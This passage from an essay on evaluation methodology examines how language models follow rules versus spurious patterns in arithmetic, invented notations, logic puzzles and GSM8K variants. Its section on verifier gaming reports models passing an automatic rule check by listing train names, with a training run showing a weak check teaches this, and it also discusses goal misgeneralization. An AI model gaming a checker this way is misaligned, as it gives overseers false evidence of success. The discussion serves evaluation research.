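Few of the errors were answers like "Paris". At level 4b, o1 answered the question in 6% of its responses and r1 in 10%, while GPT-4o and v3 never did. GPT-4o always attempted the sum but got it wrong 60% of the time. The wording therefore interfered mainly with translating the symbols or adding the numbers. Recording which digits were wrong would help to distinguish translation errors from addition errors.

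The study has few independent items, with only five sentences at each level, so a model that consistently fails on one of them loses 20 points. GPT-4o's score fell by exactly that much between the last two levels, from 60% to 40%. The reported p-value of 0.001 matches a paired test in which ten answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, which could mean that the model failed on just one more sentence. Some of the sentences also contain the phrase "answer in one word". A model that obeys it would write out less working, and the researchers acknowledge that such phrases may test something other than handling symbols.

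They conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning capacities, which is too strong given that o1 made no errors at the first four levels. They also tried a newer model, o3, on a few level-4 sentences. They print one case, in which o3 identified the sum but answered 9496 instead of 40896, and one case cannot show how often this happens. The results are better evidence that irrelevant meaning could disrupt some models of that period than that models cannot follow a new notation.

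### Rules for invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They described fictional languages to models in words, with no examples, and designed the rules so that correct output would look very unlike ordinary text. A model that relied only on which words and symbols usually occur together would therefore tend to answer incorrectly. They collected 50 outputs per rule from GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with and without its thinking mode.

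Their most useful control distinguishes following a rule from repeating the prompt's contents. Three prompts each asked for a story of about 20 sentences. The first asked only for a story in English. The second also asked for ordinary English but listed some rare letter pairs. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's outputs, the median share of letter pairs on the list was 0%, 0.2% and 56.6% respectively. OLMo and Qwen with thinking showed similarly large differences. For Llama, the difference between the last two prompts was too small to be reliable.

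Some models also produced exact translations into an invented notation, even when the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. This is good evidence against the view Zimmerman and colleagues set out to refute, that surface patterns explain everything language models do. It is weaker evidence that models follow rules reliably, because one of their main tests measured only whether translations were closer to the correct answer than random strings were. Zimmerman and colleagues also deliberately avoided mathematics and counting.

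The two studies are compatible, since Zimmerman and colleagues show that some models can follow an unfamiliar rule at least sometimes, and *Semantic Deception* shows that distracting words can make some models do so less accurately. The same control would work in arithmetic. An evaluator could explain base 9 in the prompt but ask for a sum in base 10. If the model then answered 42 for 25+16, which is the base-9 result, it would be responding to the mention of base 9 rather than to the instruction.

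### A pattern hidden in the worked examples

A prompt can also suggest a false rule without stating it. In Shah and colleagues' test, all ten dialogues in the prompt contained an expression with two unknowns. When Gopher was then given an expression with no unknowns, it generated the question "What's 6?" They repeated the test with 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer.

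Varying the number of unknowns in both directions excludes more rival rules than testing only expressions with none:

| Rule | No unknowns | One unknown | Three unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only for missing values | 0 questions | 1 question | 3 questions |
| Always ask two questions | 2 questions | 2 questions | 2 questions |
| Ask for missing values, but always ask at least one question | 1 question | 1 question | 3 questions |
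| Gopher's typical behaviour | 1 question | 1 question | 3 questions |

The first three rules all fit the ten examples, but only one of them fits Gopher's behaviour on the new expressions.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, included a similar test called "hindsight neglect". The model had to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and the outcome. In the worked examples, good bets always won and bad bets always lost, so judging by the outcome always gave the right answer. But a bet with a 90% chance of losing $10 and a 10% chance of winning $20 loses $7 on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the player happens to win.

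Larger models in several families did worse on this test, possibly because they were better at picking up the pattern in the examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the trend had reversed, with GPT-4 answering almost every item correctly, so results for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### Why a wrong goal differs from incompetence

Shah and colleagues call Gopher's behaviour goal misgeneralization. By their definition, this occurs when a model in a new setting

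- is capable of achieving the intended goal,
- does not behave in a way that fits that goal, and
- behaves in a way that fits some other goal.

A model counts as capable of a task if someone could quickly get it to perform well, for example by changing the prompt or fine-tuning it on a little data. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

Gopher's answers after its unnecessary questions are evidence that it remained capable. After the user replied "6", it gave 8 as the value of 6+2. It also solved 9−8 and −5+2 after asking for the values of 8 and 2. An incompetent model might have produced nonsense or the wrong total, but Gopher asked well-formed questions and used these replies correctly. It did make an arithmetic error when told that u was −4, giving −4 as the value of 6+u. Adding an example with no unknowns to the prompt would be a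 more direct check. If the model then stopped asking unnecessary questions, it must have been capable of answering directly.

Shah and colleagues contrast this with an agent from the coloured-spheres experiment. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent, which they treat as a failure of capability. The agent that followed the misleading bot still moved skilfully through the obstacles.

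They also give an example with no neural network. Alice picks a non-stop night flight that costs 7 units over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight at 8. Suppose a program scores flights by adding weights for cost, number of stops and flying at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, which score the three flights −10, −12 and −13. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 score them 9, 1 and 3, so they also rank her choice first. A program that learned the second set would conclude that Alice likes expensive night flights. It would then correctly act on the wrong preference whenever a cheap daytime non-stop flight was available.

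More varied training can prevent such errors. An agent trained on a simple video game where the coin was always at the far right learned to run to the end of the level, and usually ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The equivalent in a prompt is to include a few examples where the intended rule and the spurious pattern give different answers.

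### Asking the model to write the rule

Answers to individual problems are only indirect evidence of the rule a model is using, so an evaluator may prefer to ask for the rule itself. Li gave GPT-4 Turbo an expression and its value and asked which of four orders of operations would produce that value. With two-digit numbers and no worked example, the model was right 21.5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, mostly because it chose none of the options in 61% of cases. When it did choose, it was right 55% of the time.

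Rules that the model writes in its own words are more informative but harder to mark. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which each prompt described several trains and their carriages and labelled each train eastbound or westbound. The model had to write a short logical rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A program checked whether the rule gave the right label for every train in the prompt.

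Some models passed this check without finding a rule, by writing that train0 is eastbound, train1 is eastbound, and so on. Others wrote the list in the form of a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or car10_1". The demonstration page for the test, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, illustrates the difference with plants. "Plants with purple leaves are toxic" applies to new plants, but "plant_01 is toxic, plant_02 is safe" does not.

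To detect answers that only list names instead of stating a general rule, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and carriage, kept their colours and other properties, and ran the same answer again. A rule about red carriages still works after the renaming, but a list of old names fails. The program checks the same output twice, so the test needs no further output from the model. This avoids a problem with many broken-pattern tests, in which the changed item is also harder to solve.

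The table covers the 250 puzzles in the hardest group. The first two columns add up to approximately the score each model would have received without the renaming check.

| Model | Valid after renaming | Passed only with the original names | Score without the renaming check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 30.2% |
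| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Without the renaming check, GPT-5 nano would have come first, although it found a real rule for only 3% of the puzzles.

Helff and colleagues link the lists to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards models for answers that pass an automatic check. The eight models they classed as trained without it produced no lists. But neither did two OLMo models trained with it, or GPT-5 mini at low effort, so the method does not always have this effect. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. About three-quarters of all the lists came from GPT-5 nano, so the overall totals don't represent the other models well.

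Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, rewarding one for passing the ordinary check and the other for passing the renamed check. After about 250 steps, the first model's reward under the ordinary check began to exceed its reward under the renamed check. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second model showed almost no gap. This shows that a weak check can teach a model to write lists, though the experiment included only one run with each check.

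*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theoretical explanation. If a shortcut predicts the reward throughout training and is easier to learn than the real procedure, training will favour the shortcut, and more data of the same kind will not help. The paper assumes, but does not derive, that the shortcut is easier. That assumption is plausible for the hardest train puzzles, where writing a list takes much less work than finding the rule.

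The renaming check can miss a list that describes each eastbound train by its properties, such as "it has a red car and two short cars, or a blue car and three long cars". Such a rule might fit only the trains in the prompt, but it would still hold after any change of names. To catch it, an evaluator would need to try the rule on new trains or limit its length.

### Writing a program instead of answering

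In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) have a language model write rules as Python programs, then test them on new inputs. In one task, each input is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in ten undisclosed positions is odd or even. The model receives 100 labelled examples and writes up to five programs. The researchers run the programs on another 100 labelled examples, keep the one with the fewest errors, and test it on 10,000 new strings.

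The examples contain enough information to identify the ten positions. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose them, and a wrong choice matches each random label about half the time. The expected number of wrong choices that fit all 100 examples is therefore

1.7 × 10¹³ / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷

This excludes only other rules of the same form, not stranger ones like quus.

For comparison, the researchers put all 200 examples in a prompt and asked models to label new strings directly. The table shows the results for GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 model, with and without tools for running code. Guessing would score about 50%.

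| What determines the label | Labels, no tools | Program, no tools | Labels, with tools | Program, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of ones, whole string | 82% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| The same, first half only | 66% | 51.1% | 88% | 100% |
| The same, three hidden positions | 47% | 50.1% | 75% | 100% |
| The same, ten hidden positions | 47% | 50.4% | 79% | 100% |
| Whether the string is a palindrome | 79% | 50.0% | 91% | 100% |
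| Whether two kinds of bracket nest correctly | 57% | 79.9% | 59% | 100% |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash of the string | 44% | 50.2% | 46% | 50.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, showed an even larger difference on the ten-position task. With tools, it scored 45% when it labelled strings directly and 100% when it wrote a program.

Singhal and colleagues conclude that asking for labels is the wrong way to get a model to find a rule. The table supports this only for models with tools. On two tasks, GPT-5 without tools did better by labelling directly than by writing a program, and both methods were close to guessing on the tasks with hidden positions. The benefit seems to come from combining program writing with the chance to run code and test ideas.

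A correct program shows that a model can find the rule, but not that it uses the rule when it answers directly. On the ten-position task, GPT-5 with tools wrote a perfect program but got only 79% of labels right. To find out which rule a model uses, an evaluator should therefore collect both its program and its direct answers, then compare them on items where the possible rules give different labels.

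Sometimes the examples fit more than one rule. If a prompt used invented symbols for plus and times and included only items like 4+5×1 = 9, then precedence, left-to-right evaluation and dropping the last factor would all give the right answers. A model that lists all three programs has recognized this ambiguity, whereas writing just one means choosing arbitrarily.

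## Scoring the answers and ruling out other explanations

Accuracy on disagreeing items doesn't show whether an error came from the misleading pattern, a slip in the arithmetic or an unexpected format, such as "fourteen" where the scoring program expects digits. The evaluator already has programs for the task rule, f, and the pattern, g, so a few more lines can sort every answer into four groups:

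```
def sort_answer(text, x):
    n = read_number(text)
    if n is None:   return "unreadable"
    if n == f(x):   return "correct"
    if n == g(x):   return "pattern answer"
    return "other error"
```

If the misleading pattern is left-to-right evaluation, then for 2+3×4 the answer 14 is correct, 20 follows the pattern, and 24 is another error. A second misleading pattern, such as dropping the last factor, needs its own category, which here would contain answers of 5.

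A program that takes the last number in a response as the answer would read "14, not 20" as 20 and record a correct answer as a pattern answer. If a response breaks off after "3×4 = 12", the same program would record 12 as an ordinary error. It is safer to ask for a fixed phrase such as "Answer:", count any response without it as unreadable, and check a sample by hand. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) found in *GSM-SEM* that rule-based programs sometimes missed valid answers to word problems, so they added a language model as a second judge. Counting unreadable answers separately would have helped to explain the 0.1% boolean score in Yin and colleagues' study.

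### A made-up example

Suppose that a model answers 200 disagreeing expressions before fine-tuning on patterned data, and the same 200 afterwards. These numbers are invented:

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 130 | 120 |
| Pattern answer | 4 | 60 |
| Other error | 66 | 20 |
| Unreadable | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy falls from 65% to 60%, which could easily be chance. The share of pattern answers rises from 2% to 30%, which could not. The 95% interval for that rise of 28 points is roughly

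±1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/200) = ±0.066

or about 7 points either way. The same formula gives an interval of about 9 points either way for the 5-point fall in accuracy.

The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, although they come from the same items. A paired calculation would give between 6.2 and 6.8 points, depending on how many of the four original pattern answers recur, so the choice of calculation hardly matters here. All these intervals account only for the limited number of items, not for variation between random seeds.

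The model still gets 120 items right, so it doesn't follow the pattern everywhere. The evaluator should look for what the items the model gets wrong have in common. For example, if most of the 60 pattern answers come from expressions with large products, the model may do the easy multiplications and skip the hard ones.

### Controls

A rise in pattern answers can have causes other than the planted pattern. Each of these controls helps to exclude one of them:

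| Control | Explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| The model before training, on the same items | It already gave these answers |
| Equally hard items without the pattern | The disagreeing items are too hard for it |
| A model trained on data without the pattern | Any similar training would have the same effect |
| Easy items in the same format | It cannot give answers in the required form |
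| The score from guessing | It is guessing between two possible answers |

The comparison with the model before fine-tuning matters most when the pattern is a natural mistake. For instance, a pretrained model might already evaluate some expressions from left to right, and without the comparison, researchers would wrongly attribute that error to fine-tuning.

To check whether a model fails because the arithmetic is too hard, the evaluator can keep the arithmetic and remove whatever the pattern depends on. For the earlier item (3+2) + 4×6 − 21, where the rule gives 8 and the pattern gives 5, one control is 4×6 − 21 + 3 + 2. It also equals 8 and needs the same operations, but has no brackets. A model that answers 8 to the control and 5 to the original can evidently do the arithmetic. A failure on both is harder to interpret, because the new layout may confuse the model.

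The fairest comparison is with a model trained on the same number of items, in the same format and for the same length of time, but without the pattern. If such a model gave 10 pattern answers in the made-up example, the planted pattern would account for a rise of about 25 points instead of 28.

The format check is easy to neglect, but format alone can change a score drastically. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, gave Llama-3-8B 100 school mathematics problems with eight worked examples in the prompt. It got 55% right with the usual examples. On the same problems, the score fell to 21% when they reworded the solutions in those examples, and to 16% when they also added headings such as "Given" and "To find". Many of the responses were empty, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy could have mistaken a formatting failure for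 a failure to reason.

With only two possible answers, guessing needs its own calculation. On 200 disagreeing boolean formulas, a model that guesses gives about 100 pattern answers, and usually between 86 and 114. The 60 pattern answers that were so informative in arithmetic would therefore be unremarkable in logic. A model that solves a share k of the formulas and guesses the rest gives the pattern answer on a share

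(1 − k)/2

so 60 out of 200 is what we would expect from a model that solves 40% and guesses the other 60%. A rise from 4 to 60 could then mean that training had damaged the model's logic without teaching it the pattern.

### Common and rare numbers

Changing a number to break a pattern can also make an item harder because the new number is less familiar. To test this, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, counted how often each number appeared in the public pretraining text of GPT-J-6B, an early open model. They then compared the counts with the model's accuracy on sums and products of numbers below 100.

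With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 25.5% of the products right. Its accuracy was 69.2 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth. It got 80.6% of the sums right, and the gap was 29.2 points. It was over 20 points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is rarer in the text.

Memorization of whole equations does not fully explain the correlation between frequency and accuracy, because it remained when Razeghi and colleagues left out problems with frequent combinations of numbers. But the correlation cannot show that frequency causes the difference in accuracy, since small and round numbers are both common and easy to multiply. The results also come from a small 2021 model, and the gaps may be much smaller in current models.

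An evaluator can avoid the problem by using the same numbers in both kinds of item. If the last number cancels the product in the agreeing items, two of them might be

(3+2) + 4×6 − 24 = 5

(3+2) + 3×7 − 21 = 5

Swapping the last numbers produces two disagreeing items. Their correct answers are 8 and 2, but the pattern still gives 5 for both. Each number then appears as often in one group as in the other.

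### GSM-Symbolic and the size of a drop

The best-known dispute over how to interpret a drop in accuracy concerns GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models, which wrote out their reasoning. For 21 of them, the score on the original questions differed from the average on the new sets by more than one standard deviation, and it was usually higher.

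Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models might have seen the original questions in training. They also hypothesised that current language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The drop in scores on the new questions does not support so broad a conclusion. GPT-4o, for example, scored 95.0% on the original questions and 94.9% on the new ones.

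Their significance test treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact, even though those questions are a single set whose score can vary as much as any other set's. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the original questions and averaged 82.1% on 50 new sets, a drop of 5.9 points. That is about 12 times the standard error of the average, which is about 0.5 points. But scores on individual sets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the drop is only about 1.7 times the usual variation for a single set.

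Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) re-analysed the published scores. Testing each model separately, they found that three did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. When they tested seven models from different families together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new questions could be harder. In the template printed by Mirzadeh and colleagues, the original total is 62 and the answer is 14, but the new versions draw the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well two models added numbers of different lengths, then estimated how often each would get all three calculations in this template right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with a smaller range of numbers that included the original values and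 82.1% with the larger numbers. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's actual drop on the whole dataset, but it comes from a single template. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. But they reply that ordinary statistical variation is the wrong model, because a true reasoner should either always solve a given question or always fail it when only the names change. They also checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. Its arithmetic was good, but if a solution needs four equations, those rates imply at least one arithmetic slip in 4.3% of the original problems and 6.6% of the new ones.

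### What the replications found

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models on the same questions. The table compares some of the new scores with the published ones.

| Model | Original questions, 2024 | New questions, 2024 | Original questions, rerun | New questions, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 50.0% | 25.6% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama3-8b | 61.0% | 74.6% | 55.0% | 47.4% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 60.0% | 39.7% |
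| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 86.0% | 82.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 87.0% | 79.4% |

The first two rows conflict sharply, possibly because of a copying error. In the 2024 results, five Gemma and Llama base models have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new questions as the versions trained to follow instructions. Two of the five, Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, are also among the four models for which Ivanova and colleagues found a significant difference, so the doubtful figures carried over into the critique.

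In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the new questions, and scores fell by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. The difference was significant for eight models taken individually, but only for Phi-2 after a correction for testing 20 models. The other models may also have a real drop, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a five-point difference reliably. The 19 declines are not independent evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If these happened to be slightly easier, every model would tend to do worse on the new ones.

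Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers in the new questions tend to be larger. To separate this from the effect of novelty, they gave each question a number load, γ, which is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text. They then estimated

log(p/(1 − p)) = u + βv + δγ

where p is the probability of a correct answer, u is the baseline for the question's template, and v is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. The coefficient β measures the drop that number size does not explain. For four of the eight models, it was no longer significant once the calculation included γ. The measure is crude, since it ignores fractions and the difficulty of each operation, but the method carries over directly to misleading-pattern datasets. There, v would be 1 for a disagreeing item and 0 for the agreeing item that it was made from.

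Newer models lose less accuracy. Singh and colleagues found drops of about 0.5 to 3.5 points on GSM-Symbolic among models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 original problems and found that the stronger models were largely robust to changes in format and wording.

Singh and colleagues also wrote their own versions, which change the story but keep the calculation, and found larger drops. However, they first tried these versions on three other models and discarded many that all three answered the same way. That tends to remove easy questions, so part of the drop may come from the selection. An evaluator should choose test items before seeing any model's answers.

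One of Mirzadeh and colleagues' results held up against the statistical criticism. When they added a clause to the original questions that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini and from 96.0% to 77.4% for o1-preview. Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185. Counting pattern answers like this one across the dataset would have shown how much of the drop came from turning irrelevant numbers into operations.

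### Testing whether a model remembers a benchmark

A public benchmark such as GSM8K may be in a model's training data, which raises accuracy on the original questions and makes any change to them appear to hurt performance. One way to check is to give the model the beginning of a question and see whether it can complete the rest.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by giving models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem exactly.

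Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, used the partial-prompt test to investigate why reinforcement learning improves this Qwen model's benchmark scores even when the rewards are random or favour wrong answers. They ran the test before and after training with such rewards, and looked separately at the questions that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards. On MATH-500, the model became much better at completing these questions and answering them from partial prompts, but it did not clearly improve on LiveMathBench. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which showed no sign of having memorised the benchmarks, did not improve either. Yan and colleagues conclude that the training helps the Qwen model retrieve stored answers.

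The two controls make this persuasive for MATH-500, since neither a general improvement in guessing nor the training method alone would produce the difference. The evidence is weaker for MinervaMath, which they also treat as contaminated, because Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen model, given the first 60% of each problem, completed only 0.37% of them exactly. The grouping of questions is also noisy. In a later experiment, the untrained model correctly answered 78% of the MATH-500 questions it had supposedly got wrong earlier. Some of these questions may therefore have changed groups because of chance or formatting. Wu and colleagues found that adding the official chat format was enough to lower the untrained Qwen models' scores considerably.

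Prefix length also affects the results. Given the first 80% of each LiveMathBench problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each completed 5% of the problems exactly, probably because so little remained to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examined such false alarms and found none with exact matching and prefixes of 40% to 60%, which supports the original MATH-500 result. But the test can also miss contamination. Models fine-tuned from the same Qwen base models showed almost no recall, although the base models had shown a great deal, so failure to complete a question is weak evidence that a model never saw it.

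Randomly generated arithmetic largely avoids the problem, because an evaluator can create new items after the model's release. The partial-prompt test is still useful if the dataset is already public. Two random two-digit numbers alone allow 8,100 combinations, so the missing part of a random expression is almost impossible to guess, and even a few exact completions would be strong evidence of a leak.

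### Written reasoning and calculators

Whether the model may write out its reasoning also affects what the score means. A direct answer tests whether the model can choose a procedure and carry it out in one go. Written steps make the calculation easier and let the evaluator see whether the model skipped a product or multiplied incorrectly. But asking for steps can make the model use the task rule when it would otherwise have followed the pattern. In the chained-sum test, for example, writing out each addition turns one hard item into two familiar ones. The evaluator should therefore score direct answers separately from answers with written steps, and use the same mode before and after training.

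Giving a model a calculator removes most arithmetic slips, so its result on a word problem depends mainly on whether it chose the right operations. Ivanova and colleagues recommend a calculator for this reason. Długosz and colleagues similarly had models write Python functions and ran the code. When Phi-2 wrote its solutions in words, it scored 60.0% on the original GSM8K questions and 39.7% on the new ones. With the simpler of two code formats, it scored 63.0% and 66.6%. Most of Phi-2's difficulty with the new questions therefore seems to have been arithmetic, although the code prompt also changed the format of the worked examples.

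A calculator can hide which rule the model would apply to a bare expression by itself. If the model copies 2+3×4 into Python, Python follows operator precedence and returns 14. The same model would fail a rule-replacement test, since Python also applies the ordinary meaning of the plus sign. The evaluator should therefore turn tools off for bare expressions, or record and score what the model sends to the calculator. A model that sends (2+3)×4 has worked from left to right, but if it sends the expression unchanged, it has relied on Python's rule.
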